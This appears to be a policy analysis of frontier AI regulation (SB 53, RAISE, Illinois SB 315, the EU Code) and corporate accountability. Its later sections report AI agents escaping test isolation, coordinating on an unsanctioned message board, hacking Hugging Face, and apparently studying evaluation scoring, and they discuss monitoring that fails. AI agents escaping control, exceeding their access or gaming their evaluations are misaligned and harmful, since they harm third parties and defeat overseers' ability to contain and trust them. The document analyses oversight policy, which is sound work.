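The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies this approach to AI. The act covers any developer that has trained or started to train a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per learned number in the model for each token of text. A model with 500 billion learned numbers would reach the limit after about 33 trillion tokens (6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.3 × 10^13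 ≈ 10^26). Most of the duties fall only on "large" developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

Mondaq's *California's New Regulations For Developers Of Frontier AI Models* (2025) notes that when the Act passed, few companies had publicly said they were over its computing limit. It cites a projection of about 30 models over that limit by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The Act doesn't explicitly exempt developers based outside California.

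A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including its capability thresholds, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights, and the risks of using models internally. A catastrophic risk is one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A chatbot that encouraged delusions in thousands of users, one at a time, would fall outside this definition.

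When a large developer releases a new model, the Act requires it to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, which it can do in a system card. A delay in publishing, like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, would now probably break the law if the model was over the computing limit. However, the Act exempts access given mainly for evaluation, and a company might try to fit an "experimental" release into that exemption. Because the Act requires only summaries, it wouldn't fill most of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in reports on biological tests.

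Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must describe the kind of material removed and explain why, as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the original for five years, so a court can compare it with the public version. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

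The developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury resulting from theft of model weights or loss of control, and harm on the catastrophic scale. An incident that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

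In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems without hurting anyone. California said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, SB 53 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that California should have adopted his stricter bill, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

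SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. The ban could matter more than the publishing duties because it applies to blog posts and interviews as well as the required documents.

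Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under the Act.

SB 53 departs from Ayres and Braithwaite's design in an important way, because no agency approves the framework. A developer can change its framework at any time, and has 30 days to publish and justify a material change. A developer that finds a release would breach its framework could apparently amend the framework, release the model, and justify the change weeks later. The law holds a developer to its current promise, and leaves customers and critics to object if the developer weakens it.

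*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies verify their claims. So far, SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The emergency office reviews what developers send, but the Act doesn't give it power to inspect a company or test a model. The attorney general can demand documents under his general powers, as he did from OpenAI in October. The report calls SB 53 a critical first step and recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation. Some of the report's contributors have since gone to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the emergency office itself.

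### Whom the whistleblower rules protect

Employees are often the only people who know that a published statement is false. SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. In court, the employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have done the same without the report. This rule would help someone in the position of the researchers OpenAI dismissed. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and, in most cases, share those reports with their directors every quarter.

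However, the Act's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. In *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, Winshell (2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed this group. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her job has to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, so it is harder for her to safely report a danger that breaks no law.

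The Act also lets an employee report only to the attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem. Outside evaluators aren't included, so a covered employee who took a concern to METR could not rely on these provisions alone.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 use the same basic template as SB 53, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The European Union has a similar arrangement but splits it between its AI Act, which imposes duties on developers of the most powerful models, and a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, which details how to meet them. The table shows the main differences.

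| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; audits from January 2028 | Duties from August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Outside check | Developer describes its own approach | Developer describes its own approach | Annual independent audit | Outside evaluation of each model, with two exceptions |
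| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York adds an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and report on them each year. If the office builds expertise, it could become an informed reader of developers' disclosures, which most disclosure laws lack.

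From 2028, Illinois will also require developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. Neither California nor New York has a similar requirement, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2026). The Illinois law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from transparency to verification.

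That is an improvement, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, as factories in Gujarat did before the experiment there. An auditor will also find it hard to fault a developer whose framework promises only "appropriate" testing.

The European Code covers more models, because the AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training exceeds 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's limit. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's duties are mandatory, so Meta, which refused to sign, has to show in some other way that it complies. A developer that has signed must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each covered model, unless the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been through the full process, or the developer searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. Developers might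 use the second exception often, because so few evaluators are available.

Developers send much of their European reporting to the European Commission's AI Office, and the public gets summaries where they help to reduce risk. The Commission can demand further information, evaluate models itself and require developers to withdraw models from the market. California's attorney general has none of these powers under SB 53, though he can ask a court for an order under other laws.

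### California's optional auditors

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* presented them as a way to stop companies from being solely responsible for evaluating their own technology, but the final texts do less than that headline says.

Under SB 813, a state agency has until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are AI auditors that the state recognises as expert. The law doesn't require anyone to hire one or be audited (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). Developers may pay these organisations at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. If someone later sues over harm from a model, the court may consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This gives careful developers a modest reason to get one.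 According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier draft would have created a commission to write minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. The legislature removed both from the final version.

AB 1405 requires the agency to open a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company they are auditing. Earlier drafts, preserved in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would also have barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. Brundage and colleagues had recommended such a waiting period. Without one, an auditor can hope for a job offer from the company as soon as the audit ends.

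Newsom seems to have recognised that voluntary audits were not enough. Nine days after signing the two laws, he ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November how to require AI companies to have outside evaluators and independent verification of their frameworks. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), he also wanted to require developers to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which would cover cases like the Hugging Face attack.

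### When a safety claim becomes deception

A developer can be liable for a promise that no AI law required it to make. Under American consumer-protection law, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their decision. Privacy policies became enforceable this way. Websites began posting them in the 1990s, though no general law required it, and the Federal Trade Commission took action against companies that did not follow theirs. The commission usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can fine one for breaking the resulting settlement. Facebook paid $5 billion for such a breach in 2019.

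Texas applied the same idea to an AI company in 2024. Pieces Technologies sold hospitals a tool that summarised patients' records and advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. The claim was easy to challenge because it was so specific, and the state's attorney general alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, paid nothing, and agreed to explain how it calculated such figures.

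Older laws can also carry much larger penalties than SB 53. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. That case relied partly on the Unfair Competition Law, which California is now using against OpenAI. The state seeks $2,500 per violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). At that rate, 400 proven violations would total $1 million, the maximum for a single violation of SB 53.

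Investors can also sue over safety claims if a false statement about something important affected the price of their shares. American regulators can act on the same grounds. In 2022 the Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale, a Brazilian mining company, over a dam collapse that killed 270 people. It alleged that Vale had obtained false stability certificates from auditors and had assured investors in its sustainability reports that its dams were safe. Vale settled for about $56 million in 2023. Its sustainability reports were more like a developer's risk report than ordinary accounts are, but statements in them still exposed the company to liability.

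Anthropic's listing in November 2026 opened its safety statements to legal challenge by anyone who buys its shares on the market. Listed companies protect themselves by warning investors about risks, as Microsoft did in 2018 when it said that AI algorithms "may be flawed". But such a warning can mislead if the company describes something that has already happened as only a possibility.

In 2018, Google's parent company, Alphabet, discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had exposed users' private data, and kept quiet. In its next two quarterly reports, it told investors that the risks it faced had not materially changed. In 2021, a federal appeals court allowed shareholders to sue over those reports, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A listed AI developer would face the same argument if it warned that its models "could" escape their test environments after some had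 already done so.

### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

The main objection to all these laws is that punishing broken promises encourages companies to make fewer promises, or to word them too loosely for anyone to prove a breach. Loose wording can already protect companies under securities law. When Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned after violating the company's ethics code, shareholders argued that the code had misled them. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2017 because it regarded the code as a statement of aspirations, not a guarantee of anyone's behavior.

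A developer's incentive to word its promises vaguely depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose a developer considers promising 20 days of outside testing before each release and sees a one-in-ten chance that it will want to break the promise once. Under SB 53, the promise costs it at most $100,000 in expected fines, too little to justify paying a lawyer to argue over the wording. If the fine were 3 percent of $20 billion in revenue, the expected cost would be $60 million, and the developer would have a strong reason to promise "appropriate" testing instead. Higher fines make each promise more reliable but make precise promises less attractive.

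Developers' changes to their frameworks only partly fit the objection. Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause in February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect. The timing looks suspicious, though Anthropic blamed competition. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their restraint conditional on their rivals' conduct by April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so developers were evidently loosening their promises before California could punish them for breaking any.

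Anthropic also responded to SB 53 by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to satisfy the law, while keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. If courts accept this division, breaking the scaling policy would not in itself violate SB 53, although a false statement about it still could. This is roughly what we would expect if the objection were right, since the more ambitious promises would stay beyond the law's reach. But the compliance framework also covers cyberattacks, for which the scaling policy has no threshold, so the law seems to have extended Anthropic's legal duties to a risk the company had left off its own list.

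A dispute over OpenAI's wording is better evidence for the objection. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity. The group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI told Fortune it was confident it had complied. It said those safeguards were meant for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. If a developer can defend itself by citing ambiguity in its own framework, it has little reason to write clearly.

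Laws can set minimum content for a company's framework, so that it can't escape liability by leaving the difficult parts out. SB 53 does this weakly, since it requires developers to address ten subjects but allows them to be vague. For example, a developer must describe its approach to outside assessment, but the description could be short and noncommittal. The European Code is stricter. It names four risks that every signatory must assess, including harmful manipulation, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework. It also requires signatories to define levels of risk in terms of measurable capabilities and to justify the level they accept.

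Minimum content requirements work best where legislators know what the minimum should be. Legislators can already specify how many days evaluators get, which risks a framework must cover and what a report must contain, but not yet the level of virology skill at which a model becomes too dangerous to release. For thresholds like that, auditors in Illinois or New York's new office could at least ask a developer to define its terms precisely before a dispute arises. Ayres and Braithwaite's approval step would be a stronger way to get those definitions.

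### Enforcement so far

SB 53 appears to have led to no penalties in its first eleven months. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had prepared for more activity. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) reports that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". But when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, calling its safety promises deceptive, Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) and other outlets described claims under older laws and did not mention SB 53. The law's low cap on fines and narrow definition of an incident may partly explain the apparent lack of enforcement.

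SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is very low for the largest developers. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that has just reached the $500 million threshold, but only 0.005 percent for a company with $20 billion in revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed that level in 2025 and has grown since. The European maximum for a company of that size would be $600 million. Violating SB 53 could still be expensive beyond the fine, because a finding that a developer lied about safety would help customers and shareholders who wanted to sue.

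The public also can't see how well developers are meeting their reporting duties. SB 53 exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from California's public-records law, and the emergency office will publish only anonymised totals, starting in January 2027. Secrecy may encourage companies to report, but it means outsiders can't yet tell how many reports the office has received, if any.

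The federal government may override the state laws before anyone has tested them. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. Supporters tried again with a clause in the annual defence bill. Thirty-six state attorneys general wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, from the California Attorney General's Office. That attempt also failed. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president can't repeal a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution.

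SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets California accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict, so such a rule could smoothly replace that part of the Act. If Congress overrode the Act without replacing it, a developer could again withdraw its framework without breaking California law. A developer that kept the framework on its website but ignored it would still risk a deception case.

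## How the three parts strengthen and weaken one another

A law can require a developer to keep its promises, but it changes little until someone discovers a broken promise. Testing can reveal the breach, and publishing the finding can alert someone with the power to act. Self-regulation, evaluation and disclosure therefore depend on each other, but trying to strengthen one can weaken another.

### Two parts without the third

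The cheapest combination for a developer is to publish a promise that nobody tests. The American chemical industry did this in the first decade of Responsible Care. Outsiders could read the codes of conduct but couldn't tell which members followed them, so a company that spent money on compliance earned no more trust than one that spent nothing. Testing can show outsiders which members comply. It can also improve the promise, because nobody can test a promise of "strong monitoring" until a developer decides how many of its AI agents' actions it will monitor and how quickly someone must look at an alert.

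A company can also test itself against its promise and keep the result private. Engineers often fix what they find, but the company may decide that a fix is too expensive or can wait. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI admitted it had not monitored them in ways its own researchers considered important. If the researchers already held that view before the attack, OpenAI had the knowledge it needed and didn't act on it. Disclosure would have let someone else object. Because publishing the gap might have helped an attacker, OpenAI could have disclosed it confidentially to a government institute, which could then have asked when OpenAI would close it.

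When a developer publishes test results without having committed itself to a standard, readers don't know what would count as a bad result. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, and readers couldn't tell whether these were bad because OpenAI had not said how long a horizon would be too long. METR's later finding that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast was much easier to use because Anthropic had already written that a doubling would matter. Ajeya Cotra could therefore argue that the company had crossed its own threshold. A law or a customer's contract could also supply the standard, but a company will find it harder to dismiss its own standard as unreasonable.

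### The chance that a breach has consequences

Even with all three parts in place, most breaches of good safety practice could go unpunished. For a breach to have consequences, the developer's rules and tests must cover the activity where it occurs (coverage), a test or monitor must detect it (detection), the finding must reach people outside the company (publication), and one of those people must penalize the company or make it change (response). If each step has some chance of succeeding once the previous one has, the chance that a breach has consequences is the product of those four chances.

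With invented chances of 80, 60, 70 and 50 percent, the result is

0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168.

Every step succeeds at least half the time, yet only about one breach in six has consequences.

Suppose a legislature raises the penalties, and the chance of a response to a published breach rises from 50 to 80 percent. If nothing else changed, about 27 percent of breaches would have consequences. But developers now have more to lose by publishing, and the chance of publication falls from 70 to 40 percent. The share of breaches with consequences is then 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.8, or about 15 percent, slightly less than the 17 percent before the reform. The reform helps only if the chance of publication stays above about 44 percent, since 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.35 / 0.8 ≈ 0.44.

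| Invented scenario | Coverage | Detection | Publication | Response | Chance of consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 16.8% |
| Harsher response, same publication | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 26.9% |
| Harsher response, less publication | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 15.4% |
| Tests that miss nothing | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 28.0% |
| Every step at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 65.6% |

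Even with perfect tests, 72 percent of breaches would go without consequences, because the other three steps would be no better than before. Raising every step to 90 percent would cut that share to about a third.

The model treats all breaches as equal, so it would overstate accountability if developers published trivial breaches and hid serious ones. It does not account for false accusations, and it counts a response as a success even if it arrives three years late. It also leaves out the size of the penalty, although a small chance of a ruinous penalty may deter a company more than a large chance of a mild one.

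The four chances also affect one another in ways the example doesn't account for. Fear of a harsh response can reduce detection as well as publication, because a company can avoid having problems to disclose by not looking for them. A precise promise makes detection more likely because testers know what to look for.

The model also assumes that every finding passes through the company's own tests and publications, but victims and employees can discover and report a breach without the company's help. If they provide a separate 10 percent chance of consequences, the total rises from 16.8 to about 25 percent (1 − 0.832 × 0.9). Such independent reporting raises the total almost as much as tests that miss nothing would, and it is what worked at Hugging Face.

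### How one part can damage another

The developer that checks its models most thoroughly can look like the most dangerous one. For example, two developers might each have agents that take a billion actions in a year and break out of their limits 100 times. One developer monitors 90 percent of the actions and reports 90 incidents, while the other monitors 20 percent and reports 20. A customer who compares the two incident counts will choose the developer that monitors less.

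Outsiders now face this problem with real developers. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have also found that their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. Nobody outside these companies can tell whether OpenAI has had more incidents than the others or has only found more of them.

Developers could partly fix this by publishing the amount of monitoring alongside the number of incidents. In the example, both developers would then report one incident per 10 million monitored actions, and the careful one would no longer look worse. But a developer could lower its rate by monitoring mainly its safest agents, or by using a monitor that misses most incidents. An outside evaluator could test the monitor by secretly staging violations and counting how many it detects. That would require the kind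 of access METR and Redwood Research had at OpenAI over the summer.

Tests can also gradually change what a promise means. A developer can quickly run a multiple-choice virology test on every model, whereas a study of whether a model helps novices do better in a laboratory takes months. Developers under pressure to publish something with each release will tend to rely on the quicker test, and may come to treat a score on it as the threshold. The score only indirectly measures the original concern, which was whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The European Code may add to this pressure because it requires risk levels to be defined by measurable capabilities, though this also makes the promises easier to enforce.

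Developers can resist this drift by judging models against the description of the harm and treating test scores as evidence. Someone other than the developer could review every year whether the tests still fit the description. This approach leaves more room for judgement, and therefore for conclusions that suit the developer. Anthropic's judgement that certain weaknesses kept its models below the higher weapons threshold may well be right, but it is much harder to check than a score.

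A good test can undermine a promise more directly when it lets the company learn, before anyone else, that a model is about to cross a threshold. At that point, rewriting the threshold may be easier than building the safeguards. Anthropic loosened its ASL-3 security standard eight days before first applying it. It reworded the higher weapons threshold in May 2026, and redefined its threshold for automated research about four months before Cotra argued that the company had crossed it.

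This pattern also has an innocent explanation. People often learn what a threshold should have been only when a model comes close to it, so a conscientious company would also revise it then. Outsiders could judge the revisions better if developers had to publish their verdicts under both the old and the new wording for a year. Anthropic did something similar for its virology test by publishing older models' scores from both versions of the testing software. A stricter rule would apply a new threshold only to models whose training begins after the change. That would sometimes force a company to follow a threshold everyone agrees is mistaken, and it wouldn't stop a company from weakening one years in advance, when few people are paying attention.

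Outside evaluation can also make a developer's other claims look better supported than they are. SecureBio had to narrow its assessment of Astra, but a customer who sees SecureBio's name in a system card may assume that it approved everything about biology. There is a similar risk in OpenAI's response to California's lawsuit. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, the company pointed out that it had commissioned and published an independent report on the Hugging Face attack, presumably METR's. METR studied how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Its inquiry doesn't establish that OpenAI's safeguards are now adequate or that the company described them honestly, both of which the state disputes.

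Evaluators can limit the problem by listing what they did not check, and contracts could require the developer to reproduce that list whenever it cites the evaluators. Some readers will still see only the evaluator's name. A small evaluator may also hesitate to correct a developer in public if it needs that developer's permission for its next project.

### What aviation does with near misses

Aviation has found a way to get people to report their own mistakes. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

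The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting programme the following year. Pilots had good reason to be wary of admitting mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which has no such power, took over receiving the reports. NASA removes the names before it shares its findings. Under its Advisory Circular 00-46, the FAA doesn't use the reports to punish the people who file them. It also waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

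A hypothetical example shows why leniency can work where heavier fines fail. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million in fines and sales if it reported a breach, and the same amount if it hid the breach and was found out. If the chance of being found out is 20 percent, the expected cost of hiding the breach is only $2 million. To make reporting cheaper than hiding, the state would have to add a penalty of more than $40 million for concealment, since 0.2 × ($10 million + $40 million) = $10 million. If the state instead lowered the cost of reporting to $2 million, any extra penalty for concealment would make reporting cheaper. In the earlier model, leniency raises publication without requiring better detection of concealment.

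Leniency also weakens deterrence, because a company that expects to pay only $2 million for a lapse has less reason to prevent it. The FAA's exclusions limit this effect in aviation. A similar scheme for AI could cover early warnings and near misses, such as an agent that reaches a forbidden website and does nothing there, and exclude attacks that harm someone. The break-in at Hugging Face would not qualify, but any earlier signs of trouble might.

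Other differences are harder to overcome. Thousands of pilots make similar mistakes, so leaving the name off a report protects its author, but an account of a large swarm of agents would point to one of a few developers. Pilots also have a strong interest in learning from errors because they are on board the aircraft. The FAA forgives unintentional mistakes, whereas a developer's decision to run a dangerous model with little monitoring is deliberate, even if the accident that follows is not. Protection would therefore work better for an individual engineer who reports a problem than for the company. SB 53 already separates the office that receives incident reports from the attorney general who sues, but it doesn't guarantee leniency to anyone who reports.

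### What OpenAI had promised and what it knew

In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved about 700 agents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

OpenAI's written promises covered this situation only partly. Its framework required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and OpenAI gave no model that rating until September. The White House commitments of 2023 also mainly concerned models intended for public release, but these agents were in an internal test. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that one of the two models was not publicly available.

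A less well-known promise came closer. When Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. The trade newsletter Shopifreaks reports this detail second-hand, from a Politico story, in *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). But a committee that reviews models wouldn't necessarily look at the environment where the company tests them.

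In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments "under strict control and with constant oversight". If OpenAI did say this, it was the promise that applied most directly to what went wrong.

Earlier evaluations had given OpenAI good reason to expect that a capable model might cheat in a cybersecurity evaluation, and to watch such evaluations closely. OpenAI had treated one of its models as High for cybersecurity since February, so it knew that such models could be capable attackers. In June, METR had found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated unusually often. These tests involved other models or other settings, and nobody could have predicted this particular attack from them.

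The California Attorney General's Office makes a stronger claim, which no court has tested. It alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. This wording leaves open which happened. Ignoring the signs would be much worse, because in the earlier model it means that the company did nothing even though detection worked, whereas missing them is a failure of detection.

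The complaint also criticises OpenAI for deliberately leaving out or removing its public safeguards while it experiments with models and trains them. The practice is normal, since evaluators often need a model that doesn't refuse, but it makes a thorough evaluation more dangerous than ordinary use. A developer that removes the safeguards from a capable model has to compensate with stronger containment and closer monitoring, and OpenAI later admitted that its monitoring was not good enough.

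### Who found out and what they published

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the attack ended. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and announced an "unprecedented cyber incident" the next day, the Associated Press reports.

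Hugging Face, the victim, therefore detected an attack that OpenAI should have caught itself. That was partly luck, because Hugging Face is an AI company with the expertise to investigate an unusual intrusion. The Australian government learned only in September, from OpenAI, that OpenAI's models had accessed its websites in June. Once OpenAI had connected the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, though, it told the public within about a day, which is fast for any industry.

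In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that the models had got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet and had compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure as well as Hugging Face's systems. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* quotes the company calling the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now "take dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring.

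OpenAI also said that the incident had not affected customer data, presumably meaning that of its own customers. According to Xinhua, Hugging Face reported that the intruders had accessed five of its customers' datasets. Both statements can be true, but someone who read only OpenAI's might have concluded that nobody's data was involved. Hugging Face's account was therefore a useful check on OpenAI's.

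METR, which published its independent inquiry on the same day as OpenAI's report, added that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not sanctioned. About 700 of them had joined the attack. Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to get the answers to a cybersecurity test, but METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the scoring worked.

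If METR is right, the finding is more worrying for evaluation in general than a stolen answer key, which spoils one test and leaves the evaluator free to replace the questions. An agent that understands the scoring could learn to produce whatever results the evaluators reward, including on tests of its own behaviour. METR's conclusion about motives is tentative, however, because the investigators had little time on site.

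The inquiry still added an outside account of OpenAI's failure, which was useful because readers had little reason to trust the company's own report. But the inquiry depended on OpenAI to let the investigators in and provide the records.

### The response before California went to court

OpenAI was the first to change its conduct. It strengthened its monitoring over the summer and announced in August that it had paused part of its training. It also asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It is hard to say how much of this was a response to outside pressure. OpenAI also needs its agents to stay within their limits for commercial reasons, and a company that expects stricter rules may prefer to help write them.

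A coalition of 15 states then demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, states that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, but the attack came from models in an internal test. The error matters a little because a rule about releases would not have prevented the attack.

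Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of the month, while also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was complying with state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, eighteen weeks after the attack ended.

California's lawsuit shows that a government can act against a developer even when it benefits from the industry. The Los Angeles Times reports that AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion in venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus.

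### California's case against OpenAI

The complaint names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company the foundation controls. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its development and testing, and let agents access other organisations' systems without permission. The complaint's title page cites two older laws but not SB 53. One of them, the Unfair Competition Law, prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its ban on "unlawful" practices lets a plaintiff sue over a breach of another statute, so a violation of SB 53 could in principle support a claim. However, California said in the summer that the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident.

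The other law lets public officials ask a court to end a public nuisance, which is something that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. Lawyers more often use this kind of claim against polluters, and it is unclear how a court will apply it to AI research.

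The deception claim depends on what OpenAI told the public, so a developer that had said less about its safety practices would be harder to sue on those grounds. The nuisance claim doesn't depend on any promise, so if courts accept it, a developer can't escape liability by keeping quiet or making its framework vaguer. That would remove some of the incentive to do either.

The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also asks for a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would be $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, as courts have sometimes done in advertising cases, the total could be far higher. The orders would probably matter more to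 OpenAI than penalties near $400,000.

#### Eighty incidents, 27 of them public

The complaint's most important allegation for disclosure, as Xinhua reports it, is that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. If that is correct, an authority with a subpoena learned of many incidents that the public did not, and OpenAI had published at most about a third of those it knew about, which is close to the 40 percent in the pessimistic version of the earlier model.

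OpenAI itself reported the 80 cases, and IBTimes UK points out that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Bonta's public remark that the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents" could easily suggest otherwise. Some of the others may have been trivial, and OpenAI may have had good reasons not to publish them, but the public can't tell without at least a short description of each.

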